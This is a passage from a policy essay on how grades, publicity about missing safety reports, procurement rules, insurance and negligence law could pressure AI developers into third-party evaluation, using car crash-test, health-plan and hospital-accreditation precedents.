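No frontier developer is known to have changed its conduct because of a grade. Meta is the likeliest candidate, since it improved its framework and testing between two editions of the index. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller frameworks in that period, which the institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines are a simpler explanation than the grades, especially as xAI's grade fell.

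Developers' conduct got worse in some ways while the ratings were being published. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation. The risk of embarrassment from either rating does not seem to have deterred the companies.

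AI ratings may still have an effect. Companies rarely credit their critics, and an employee may have used a bad grade to win an internal argument. Renault's response to its near miss is easy to trace because the Laguna had a known score, a known threshold and a second test. An AI company that gets a D from experts who set their own weights can't know exactly what would earn a C. SaferAI comes closer to Euro NCAP because it gives each company specific suggestions on each of its 65 criteria. Rating bodies could go further by showing companies their provisional results, giving them a few weeks to fix problems, and publishing what changed.

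AI rating bodies could also test whether their grades change what companies do. The burst of car redesigns in 1995 was informative because IIHS had announced its new crash test in advance. An AI rating body could similarly announce that its next edition will grade one practice, such as giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days, but not a similar one. If companies improved only on the graded practice, and no new law required it, the grade would be the most likely reason.

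## Publicity about refusals and missing results

The Future of Life Institute's experts marked companies down for disclosing too little. Customers could do the same. If they assumed the worst about every developer that published no test results, almost every developer would want to publish some, a process economists call unravelling. In practice many buyers don't notice missing results, so campaigners and journalists try to put pressure on developers by drawing attention to the omissions.

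### How unravelling works

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free.

If no firm publishes its quality, buyers expect the average, which is 3. Firm 5 is worth more than that, so it publishes. The silent firms now average 2.5, so firm 4 publishes too. The average of the remaining three falls to 2, so firm 3 publishes. That leaves firms 1 and 2 with an average of 1.5, so firm 2 publishes. Only firm 1 is still silent, and buyers can work out that its quality is 1.

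The argument requires that firms know the quality of their own products and that buyers know the firms know it. Publishing must be cheap, and lying must be impossible or at least easy to catch. Buyers must also agree on which products are better, notice when a firm is silent, and think about why.

A modest cost is enough to stop the process early. If proving quality costs 0.6, firm 3 still publishes, because it gets 2.4 (3 minus 0.6) by publishing and only 2 by staying silent with the other two. Firm 2 then stays silent, because it gets 1.4 (2 minus 0.6) by publishing and 1.5 by staying silent with firm 1.

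The assumption that firms know their own quality is doubtful for AI. A developer that never ran an uplift trial has no result to hide, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ran a trial and disliked the result. This gives a developer worried about the result a reason not to run the trial. Buyers may also disagree about what is better, since a model that is good at hacking appeals to some customers.

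Inattentive buyers cause a different problem. Suppose half the buyers don't think about silence and assume that any silent firm has the overall average quality of 3. The other half correctly value silent firms 1 and 2 at 1.5. The average buyer then values them at

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

Firm 2 gains by staying silent, because publishing would get it only 2. Firm 1 gains much more from silence, because its product is worth only 1. Firm 3 still publishes, because staying silent would get it at most 2.5.

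More generally, if a share n of buyers is inattentive and the rest expect firms 1 and 2 to be silent, buyers on average value each of the two firms at 1.5 + 1.5n. This is more than 2 whenever n is above one third, so firm 2 can stay silent even when most buyers reason correctly.

### Whether people notice silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender knew a number that a receiver had to guess. The sender could reveal or withhold the number, but could not lie about it. Receivers did best by guessing accurately, while senders did best when the guess was high.

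Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they didn't see. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. AI customers get hardly any such feedback, since someone who chooses a model with no safety report will probably never learn what the report would have contained.

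Film studios refuse to let critics see about one film in ten before it opens, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012), and Camerer and Lovallo note that these films tend to be below average. If filmgoers understood this, a missing review would put them off about as much as a bad one. But in *To Review or Not to Review* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 per cent more revenue at the domestic box office.

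These films also tended to disappoint fans, which suggests that fans had expected better. But studios choose which films to withhold, and may choose ones that would have sold well anyway. Brown and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the difference.

US health plans are a closer parallel to AI developers, because many plans published results and then stopped. In the late 1990s, health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which insure their members and organise their care, could submit quality scores to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an accreditation body. One score was the share of eligible women who had had a mammogram. A plan could let the committee publish its scores, submit them but keep them private, or submit nothing.

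McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, tracked which health plans stopped publishing their quality-of-care scores. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49 per cent) stopped the next year. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23 per cent) stopped in 1999.

The researchers ranked the plans on nine measures of care and divided them into thirds. In 1998, the odds that a plan in the bottom third would stop publishing were 3.6 times those of a plan in the top third. In 1999, they were 5.7 times as high. Because these ratios compare odds rather than probabilities, a ratio of 3.6 would mean, for example, that just over half of the bottom third stopped if a quarter of the top third did.

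Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing their scores still submitted them privately, so the cost of collecting the data can't explain most of the decisions to stop. The scores also differed substantially between plans. In the 1997 group, an average of 74.7 per cent of 13-year-olds had completed their immunisations in the top third of plans, compared with 32.4 per cent in the bottom third.

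McCormick and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that plans feared another low score and that hiding it carried little stigma. Until shortly before the study, a plan could keep its scores secret and still get full accreditation. The researchers had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking, and they had to use each plan's previous scores in place of the ones it withheld. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reported critics' objection that the data were old. That objection was fair for a plan that had improved since 1999, but it doesn't explain why the worst plans were the most likely to withhold their scores.

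Selective publication also distorts the average published score. If firms 1 and 2 in the earlier example stop publishing, the average rises from 3 to 4 even though no product has improved. Averages of AI developers' published safety results could mislead in the same way.

Even when scores are public, people may look only at the ones that match their own experience. In 1999 and 2000, 40 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, received report cards on health plans by post. A study that Dafny co-wrote found that members' satisfaction scores on the cards affected enrolment, but other measures, such as the mammography rate, did not. People who ignore such measures when they are published are unlikely to be alarmed when one is missing.

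### Labels for missing ratings

One remedy is to disclose that a result is missing where buyers will see it. In 2005, the US Congress required the price sticker on a new passenger vehicle's side window to show either the vehicle's government crash ratings or a statement that it had none (Federal Register, 2011). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the ratings, applied the law to vehicles made from 1 September 2007 (*New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Safety Labeling*, 2006). The manufacturer attaches the sticker, and the dealer has to leave it there until the first buyer takes delivery.

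NHTSA's current rule, *Vehicle labeling of safety rating information*, requires the label of a car with only some ratings to show "Not Rated" in bold type next to those ratings. The maker may write "To Be Rated" instead if NHTSA has confirmed in writing that it will test the car. If a car has no ratings, its label must state that the government has not rated it.

A label like this could restart unravelling. In the earlier example, firm 2 kept quiet because half the buyers ignored silence. If a label cut that share to a quarter of buyers, the average buyer would value the silent firms at 1.875, and firm 2 would do better by publishing.

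The US rule is a rather weak version of this remedy. The label for a car with no ratings can be as small as 4.5 by 1.5 inches, less than half the minimum area of a label with ratings. The rule also exempts pickup trucks, although Ford and General Motors said they would label theirs voluntarily.

A bigger weakness is that a car may be "Not Rated" just because too few are sold. NHTSA decides which cars to test and, as it explained in 2006, tests only models that sell in high volumes. A buyer who assumed the worst about an unrated car would often be wrong.

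A label for AI models would therefore need to give the reason for a missing result. The page where a customer chooses a model could show who had tested it, for which dangers and when. If nobody had tested it, the page could show whether the developer had refused a test or no evaluator had asked for one. If an evaluator had tested it but kept the result secret, as sometimes happens with government tests, the page could show that too.

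A missing result is much more informative when there are fewer innocent reasons for it. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have alarming test results, and their developers publish none of them. If results for 40 of the other 80 models are also missing, because of late paperwork or secrecy agreements, then 20 of the 60 missing results are alarming. Someone who assumed the worst about each one would be wrong two times out of three. If a fixed deadline and a standard form cut the innocent cases from 40 to 8, then 20 of the 28 missing results would be alarming, or 71 per cent.

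### The Nissan Tsuru

Campaigners can also concentrate on one product. Latin NCAP, the crash-test programme for Latin America, did this with the Nissan Tsuru, a cheap saloon popular with Mexican taxi drivers that did not have airbags as standard. Latin NCAP's *Nissan Tsuru / Sentra B13* (2013) gave the car zero stars, with 1 point out of 17 for protecting adults and none out of 49 for protecting children. Much of the car's body collapsed.

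Nissan kept selling the Tsuru, and owners don't seem to have minded. The car ranked first for customer satisfaction among subcompacts in the market-research firm J.D. Power's Mexican surveys for 2013 and 2014, according to Gardner Business Media's *Nissan Tsuru Crash & End*.

In November 2015, consumer groups joined Latin NCAP and its partner Global NCAP in a campaign against zero-star cars, as Consumers International's *Campaign success* (2016) recounts. In April 2016, Latin NCAP's *The Nissan Tsuru has been involved in over 4000 deaths* counted 4,102 deaths between 2007 and 2012 in crashes involving the Tsuru. The number made a good headline, but it doesn't show how many of the dead were in the Tsuru, and such a common car would be in many fatal crashes even if it were safe.

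Nissan replied that the Tsuru "meets the safety regulations in the markets where it is sold", according to Fox News' *Mexico Nissan defends Tsuru after testers call it dangerous*. This was a weak defence because Mexico required little more than brakes, tyres and mirrors.

On 26 October 2016, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru the following May. The next day, the campaigners crashed a Tsuru into its safer US counterpart, the Nissan Versa, at a combined speed of 80 mph. They concluded that the Tsuru's driver would probably have died. In Global NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign*, Latin NCAP's secretary general, Alejandro Furas, said he believed Nissan had acted because of the campaign. He also asked why Nissan should sell at least 15,000 more of the cars before May.

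The timing supports Furas only in part, because a new law was going to end the Tsuru anyway. On 9 May 2016, Mexico's economy ministry published *Norma Oficial Mexicana NOM-194-SCFI-2015*, a safety standard for new cars. It took effect in early November, and its rules on crash protection and anti-lock brakes were to apply to existing models four model years later. Airton Cousseau, then Nissan's president in Mexico, said that the Tsuru's structure could not accommodate airbags and that the car would "have to leave" at some point, according to The Yucatan Times. Nissan expected sales to end in 2020, according to Puntualizando, a Mexican news site.

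The law explains why Nissan had to discontinue the Tsuru, but not why it did so in 2017. Nissan was selling about 40,000 a year. Assuming sales would have held steady, stopping in May 2017 instead of at the start of 2020 kept roughly 100,000 off the road. The campaign may deserve credit for some of that. Under the law alone, the Tsuru might have stayed on sale even beyond the start of 2020. CarNews' *NOM 194 de Seguridad, retrazada y sin aplicarse* reported that the standard was still not fully in force three years after publication.

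But Nissan may have had commercial reasons to stop early. Palco Quintanarroense, a Mexican newspaper, reported that higher output at two other plants and the new Nissan Kicks would make up for the lost production. Nissan announced the decision a day before the crash test, which looks like a response to publicity. However, publicity may have affected only the timing of the announcement, which is much easier to change than a production plan.

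The campaign's effect is also hard to separate from the law's. The standard lists Latin NCAP and a Mexican consumer group among the organisations that helped to prepare it, alongside the car industry's own association. Publicity may have affected the Tsuru more by influencing the law than by embarrassing Nissan.

Nissan responded faster with another car, the Tiida saloon. Autocar Professional's *Nissan withdraws non-airbag equipped Tiida saloon following Latin NCAP crash tests* (2015) reported that Nissan withdrew the basic version in April 2015, as soon as Latin NCAP had given it zero stars, and said it would fit airbags. Airbags could be fitted to the Tiida, unlike the Tsuru. Publicity seems to work quickly when the fix is easy, and the same may be true of AI. A developer that already has an unpublished test report can release it within days, while one that would have to run new tests or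 rebuild its safeguards has more reason to wait for the criticism to pass.

### Late and missing AI model reports

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a model card or system card that describes the model's limitations and safety test results. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many accounts the best AI model in the world at the time, without one. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken promises it had made to the US government and at international summits.

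A week later, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report seems to have appeared in late June, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

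The criticism may have sped up the release of the first card, since it came out soon after the press reports. Google's own timetable explains the timing of the longer report at least as well as the criticism does, because Google had already said the report would follow general availability.

It isn't clear that Google broke a promise. At the White House in 2023, it committed to publishing reports on significant new public releases but set no deadline, so a report could come months late without clearly breaking the commitment.

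On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. TIME reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. One signatory, Baroness Kidron, wanted to know who had tested the model. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers later that year, Google DeepMind still did not name its outside testers, though it described their work. They had three to five weeks of access with the safety filters off. Google DeepMind identified the model they tested as a preview labelled "05-06", apparently for 6 May. At least some of this "pre-deployment" testing therefore probably took place after the public had begun using an earlier version.

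xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published a model card in August. It then told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. By its account, they had a helpful-only version for more than five weeks. That is longer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported for their own testers. But nobody can ask an anonymous evaluator whether it is true. Unravelling depends on disclosures that buyers can trust, and this one is little better than silence.

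The table compares what six developers had disclosed about outside testing in the institute's late 2025 comparison and by June 2026.

| Developer | Late 2025 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: testing described, no names | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Meta | Llama 4: no mention of outside testing | Muse Spark: Apollo Research, Irregular and others |
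| xAI | Grok 4: testing described, no names | Grok 4.1: no names, and no answer to the institute's survey |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: China's CAICT, on "general safety issues" | GLM 5: told the institute it had commissioned no test before release |
| DeepSeek | R1: no mention | V4: none on public record |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: no mention | Qwen 3.5 Max: none on public record |

Google DeepMind and Meta became more open after the complaints. Google eventually supplied the kind of information Baroness Kidron had asked for, although about a later model. Meta had also drawn criticism for a Llama 4 model card that Fortune considered about as sparse as Google's. But both companies were also preparing for new laws, so their greater openness can't be credited to publicity alone.

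xAI disclosed less in 2026 than it had the year before. Complaints about Grok 4 got it to publish a document but not to keep answering questions. Its agreement with CAISI suggests that it would rather show its models to a government agency than tell the public about them. Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no test, which is unflattering but more useful than silence.

These cases suggest that publicity is more likely to get documents published than to get models tested. A company can end a complaint about a missing report by publishing a thin one. Critics then have to explain why the report is inadequate, which is harder to get across than "Google published nothing".

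### Who reacts to silence about AI

Unravelling relies on customers to react to a missing report, but they are probably the audience least likely to do so. A missing report did not stop people from admiring Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers can judge how well a model writes or programs by using it, much as Tsuru owners could judge whether their cars were reliable, but neither group learns much about rare disasters that way. Since most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, even a customer who noticed that a report was missing might not care.

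People who work at AI developers are better placed to notice a missing report. Employees of competing developers know what a normal safety report contains and how long it takes to write, and some of them spoke up about Grok 4. They also have an interest in making a competitor look bad, so their complaints need checking. Some of a developer's own employees know whether a test took place and how it went. They could do the most to embarrass a silent company, but they may risk their jobs by doing so. It is not known whether anyone has ever turned down a job at a developer because of a missing report.

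Investors may not penalize a developer for withholding results. Pruitt and Hoffer found that televised crash tests had no effect on car makers' share prices, and a missing test result is less vivid than footage of a crash. Large investors can also ask to see results privately. Some health plans showed their scores to big purchasers while refusing to publish them, and AI developers could do the same with investors. An investor that sees a bad result in confidence may sell its shares or demand changes, but it has little reason to tell anyone else.

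Legislators have reacted most visibly. Parliamentarians signed a letter to Google DeepMind complaining about a missing report on one model. Press reports that called Meta the last US holdout in 2026 probably also mattered because officials were reading them. Annoyed lawmakers can also act, as carmakers found in Mexico and India after embarrassing crash tests.

But even the legislators treated Google's silence only as a broken promise. They did not infer from it, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would suggest, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. That was sensible, because the report might have been late for many mundane reasons. No audience for AI safety results yet seems to routinely assume the worst about a silent developer, so a developer with something to hide can usually delay its results without much harm to itself.

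Drawing on evidence from laboratory games, VoxEU argued that policymakers should help customers understand what it can mean when a company withholds information. For AI, an inexpensive first step would be a public list of evaluation requests. Each entry would give the model, the evaluator, the access requested, the date and the developer's answer. Transluce has already agreed to publish which of its requests OpenAI declines, and a wider list would extend this to companies that refuse evaluators altogether. A developer could add its reasons, and readers could check whether it had given the same ones for earlier models.

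Evaluators may be reluctant to keep a public list of refusals and missing results, because they depend on developers' goodwill for their next test. A university or consumer organisation that never asks developers for access would be a better choice.

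## Purchasing rules, insurance and liability

Few individual customers penalise a company for a missing test result, but a large organisation can make it a rule to buy only products that have passed a certain test. A developer can still legally refuse the test, but it loses the sale. Insurers can also make refusing expensive by charging more for cover, and courts can do so by awarding damages after an accident.

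### Australia's five-star fleets

In 2011, the Australian government adopted a rule of this kind for its own vehicles, using ratings from ANCAP, the Australasian New Car Assessment Program. The government had joined ANCAP the year before and was helping to fund it. On 2 May, the Australian Government (2011) announced that new passenger cars in its fleet would need four stars immediately and five, the maximum, from 1 July. Light commercial vehicles would need four stars from July 2012, subject to operational requirements.

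Toyota's Camry went from four stars to five that year. CarAdvice's *2011 Toyota Camry, Hybrid Camry earn five-star ANCAP safety rating* reported that Toyota had added seat-belt reminders for passengers and better protection for the driver's knees, and that the government's rule had "largely prompted" the upgrade. The improved cars went into production in May, so Toyota must have started work before the announcement. Some state governments were already adopting similar rules.

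The mining company BHP Billiton went further on 18 May 2012. GoAuto's *BHP Billiton changes the rules* (2012) reported that every new light vehicle BHP bought worldwide would need five stars, and that the whole fleet had to comply by January 2016. The rule covered the roughly 10,000 light vehicles BHP owned or leased and another 45,000 vehicles that contractors brought onto its sites.

At the time, popular utes (Australian pickup trucks) such as the Toyota HiLux had only four stars, according to The Motor Report's *BHP Billiton Announces 5-Star Safety Requirement For Entire Fleet*. Toyota brought forward an update to give the HiLux five stars from October 2013, and planned five stars for its LandCruiser 200 from early 2013. GoAuto credited BHP with prompting both changes. It also reported that the older LandCruiser 70 would never earn five stars and would probably disappear within five years.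 But Toyota reworked the single-cab version, which got five stars in 2016. When a maker says a standard is impossible to meet, it may only lack enough incentive to meet it.

BHP had its own reasons for the rule. It had been spending A$25,000 to A$30,000 per ute on bullbars, roll protection and other equipment. When it had some of these utes crash-tested, the footwell buckled in one with a bullbar, though it had not in the standard model. Buying five-star vehicles and leaving them mostly unmodified cut the cost of preparing each one to less than A$15,000. Few AI customers have a comparable reason to insist on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

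A five-star rule excludes unrated cars as well as one-star cars, so a maker gains nothing by avoiding the test, even if the buyer's staff never think about why a rating is missing. The rule can also affect private buyers. ANCAP (2011) put fleet purchases at about half of new vehicle sales in Australia and noted that government cars usually reached the private market within two or three years.

This evidence comes from individual models, not from a measurement of the whole market. Australia was also making electronic stability control compulsory for new cars between 2011 and 2013, which would have improved many of them anyway. Fleet rules also did not stop makers from selling unsafe cars to other buyers. GoAuto reported that an association of fleet managers welcomed BHP's decision but asked for a legal minimum, because dealers could still sell cars with two stars.

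Fleet buyers later had to deal with old ratings. Drive's *Crunch time for Nissan Navara, Mitsubishi Triton, Toyota Prado, Mitsubishi Pajero Sport* explained that some ratings would expire at the end of 2022, so a mine that required five stars could accept a Navara delivered in December but have to reject an identical one delivered later. The expiry made sense because the tests had become harder. The federal government now looks for a five-star rating from the past three years, and 58 models had one when ANCAP welcomed the change. An AI buyer would need a much shorter limit and should tie the result to a particular version of the model.

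### Hospital accreditation and Medicare

US hospitals face a buyer that few of them can do without. The American College of Surgeons began inspecting larger hospitals in 1918 and found that only 89 of 692 met its minimum standard. It burned the results instead of publishing them. In the early 1950s, a private body now called the Joint Commission took over the inspections, which hospitals could still decline.

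When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it treated hospitals accredited by the commission as meeting most of the conditions for payment. Accreditation stayed voluntary in name but became a main route to Medicare's money. Medicare now pays for roughly a quarter of US hospital care, so a hospital that could not bill it would struggle to survive.

A hospital that dislikes the Joint Commission can choose another approved accreditor or ask for a state inspection, but it normally has to pass one of these inspections to be eligible for payment. AI buyers could similarly accept results from any evaluator on an approved list. A developer that distrusted METR could then go to Apollo Research or a government institute, and would find it harder to use a dispute with one evaluator to justify refusing them all.

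Developers might choose the most lenient evaluator. Medicare's administrators try to limit the same risk with hospitals by approving the accreditors and sending government inspectors to re-check a sample of accredited hospitals. Buyers of AI would need a similar check, such as a second evaluator that repeats some of the tests.

### When refusing costs more than submitting

A purchasing rule works on a self-interested developer when the profit it would lose by refusing is greater than the cost of submitting. Let V be the developer's yearly sales, m its profit margin, s the share of sales to buyers who insist on the test, and C the yearly cost of submitting. The developer submits when

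sVm > C

Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $20 billion a year at a 50 per cent profit margin, and evaluation would cost it $400 million in delays. If 3 per cent of its revenue comes from buyers that require evaluation, refusing costs it $300 million in profit, so it refuses. Submitting becomes cheaper once that share passes 4 per cent. If large companies copy the rule and the share reaches 15 per cent, refusing costs $1.5 billion, so the developer submits.

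The table varies the assumptions.

| Situation | Cost of refusing | Cost of submitting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent of revenue carries the condition | $300 million | $400 million | Refuses |
| 3 per cent, but testing early checkpoints removes three-quarters of the delay | $300 million | $100 million | Submits |
| 15 per cent | $1.5 billion | $400 million | Submits |
| 15 per cent, but buyers waive the rule for four-fifths of those sales | $300 million | $400 million | Refuses |
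| 15 per cent, with a 25 per cent chance of a damaging finding that would cost $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.65 billion | Refuses |

Australian governments at all levels buy 34,500 new vehicles a year, according to ANCAP, or about 3 per cent of a market of roughly 1.2 million. A government rule was still enough to prompt changes to the Camry, perhaps because the changes were minor. Making the test cheaper can therefore do as much as finding more buyers.

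The calculation may overstate what a developer loses. If computing power is scarce, a developer that loses one customer can sell the same capacity to another. If it replaced half the lost sales in the 15 per cent case, refusing would cost $750 million, still enough to make it submit. At a share of 5 per cent, replacing half the lost sales would cut the cost of refusing from $500 million to $250 million, and the developer would refuse.

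### What governments require of AI suppliers

The US government has begun to write AI testing into its contracts, although it mainly tests whether the product suits its own needs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a contract clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government may also stop using a model at any time, and suppliers must report within seven days any change that weakens a model's safeguards.

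*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes two further terms. Before replacing a model, a supplier must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government can also run its own benchmarks on the system as its staff use it. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, just enough for the 20 that the lowest access level requires.

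According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A supplier therefore could not use a standard ban on benchmarking to stop the government's tests. The wording also seems broad enough for agencies to test for hacking or biological knowledge. But they would be testing a finished product with its safeguards on, often after the public had begun using it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft expressly exempted suppliers from disclosing model weights or trade secrets.

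GSA can also get help from CAISI under an agreement the two signed in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the agreement as support for USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI tools. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would choose benchmarks and run hands-on tests before agencies built the models into their work. This testing is the closest thing to a third-party evaluation before purchase, but the agreement does not bar agencies from buying a model that CAISI hasn't tested for dangerous capabilities.

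Military and intelligence agencies have their own instructions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. It requires them to test the AI they adopt for security and reliability, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. The public text does not require suppliers to have a third party evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, but the memorandum called for a classified annex, which might contain stricter terms.

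The same memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Since testing is one of those policies, an agency could perhaps use this requirement against a supplier that kept refusing tests. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) instead interprets the requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

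European public buyers can use optional model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, that cover risk management, documentation and the buyer's right to audit. The UK government's AI playbook of February 2025 advises departments on how to buy and test AI systems. Both are mainly about whether a system is suitable and lawful for the buyer's purpose, such as sorting benefit claims. Neither makes a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities a condition of sale.

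Such a condition could be fairly short. A buyer could refuse to buy a frontier model unless an approved evaluator had spent at least 20 business days testing that version for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and published a summary. A major update would require a new test. The buyer would not have to run any tests itself, just as BHP did not have to rate the HiLux.

The rule would reach further if it covered contractors. BHP's contractors had more than four times as many vehicles as BHP did, so including them multiplied its influence. GSA's clause generally does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally. Extending a testing condition to those tools would put a larger share of a developer's revenue at stake without the government buying anything more. Small contractors would need an easy way to check which models qualified.

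Private companies could also copy the government's terms, as Zava recommends for the right to try a replacement model. They have a reason to want that right, since a new model may break their software. They have less reason to ask whether the model can help make a biological weapon, so the requirement for independent evaluation would probably have to come from companies that bear some of the risk, such as banks and hospitals worried about cyberattacks.

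### Whether a government can do without its supplier

A threat to stop buying works only if the supplier believes it. A government that depends on the best available model may need the developer more than the developer needs the government, especially if private customers would buy the computing power instead. The buyer will enforce its rule only if it values the evaluation more than the refused model's advantage over the next best one.

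The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard this can be. During contract negotiations in February, Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). All federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Yet Klare reported in September that many agencies were still using Claude in some form, and the dispute had gone to court.

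The government was evidently willing to use its buying power against Anthropic, a leading developer, though the dispute was about terms of use rather than testing. The threat did not settle the dispute quickly, and agencies found Claude hard to give up. But Anthropic was defending limits that it may value more than the revenue. A developer that refuses evaluation mainly to save time or avoid embarrassment should respond more to financial pressure.

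The government's threat to drop a developer that refuses testing is more believable when it has several suppliers. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the Defense Department has agreements with eight AI vendors for classified work. The June memorandum calls for buying the most advanced models from multiple vendors. If one of the eight refuses a test that the others accept, the department can move its work to the others. If all eight refuse, it probably has to give in. A purchasing rule is therefore better at getting the last holdout to accept testing than at getting the first developer to agree.

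Waivers could undo much of this. The memorandum lets agencies waive its rule on ending contracts for up to a year. If a testing rule allowed similar waivers, a developer that replaced its model every ten weeks could release five models under a single waiver. A better waiver would cover one named model and expire when the developer replaced it.

Suppliers can also bargain over the rule before it takes effect. GSA softened its clause after objections to a draft in March, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints. The final version dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", but GSA kept its right to test and strengthened its right to suspend a model. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Suppliers may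 accept tests more readily than some other government demands.

Developers could reasonably worry that a government would use testing to punish them for something else. For example, GSA may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and an official already angry with a company could overinterpret the results. Governments would reduce this worry by accepting reports from independent evaluators who use methods fixed in advance.

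### Insurers

Car insurers fund IIHS crash tests because they pay when people get hurt. A driver's liability insurance also pays for injuries to other people, so insurers care about more than their own customers' safety. An insurer that had to pay for damage an AI model did to strangers would likewise care about dangers the model's users might ignore.

Some insurers have responded to AI by declining to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. An exclusion makes AI riskier for a business to use, but if it applies equally to tested and untested models, it puts no pressure on developers to accept evaluation. To create that pressure, insurers would have to offer cover, or lower premiums, only for models that had passed an outside evaluation.

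The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance to certification. Under its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, outside auditors check a company's controls and testers try to make its agents misbehave. Companies that pass can get insurance against failures such as leaked data or harmful actions. An insurer that pays claims has a good reason to keep its standard strict, but it also needs to certify enough customers to stay in business.

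Such schemes mostly concern companies that build products on AI models or use them at work. A frontier developer would feel the pressure indirectly, when customers asked for an evaluated model to get insurance. That could still be effective, because revenue from these private customers would also depend on evaluation.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because policies limit how much they pay. An evaluation that halved the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save society an expected $250 million a year. But if the developer's policy pays at most $500 million, the evaluation would save the insurer only an expected $2.5 million a year. The insurer could not afford a discount much larger than that, and a discount of that size would make almost no difference to a developer facing $400 million in delay costs.

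Insurers also lack claims records for AI like those they use to price car insurance. Most car crashes happen independently, whereas one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers may therefore charge more to cover their uncertainty or decline to offer coverage. Outside evaluations could help them distinguish between models, but someone would first have to show that the results predict losses.

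### Whether refusing a test could be negligent

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. In the United States, a well-known way of thinking about reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a runaway barge. Applied to an evaluation, Hand's approach suggests that refusing is unreasonable when

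B < dH

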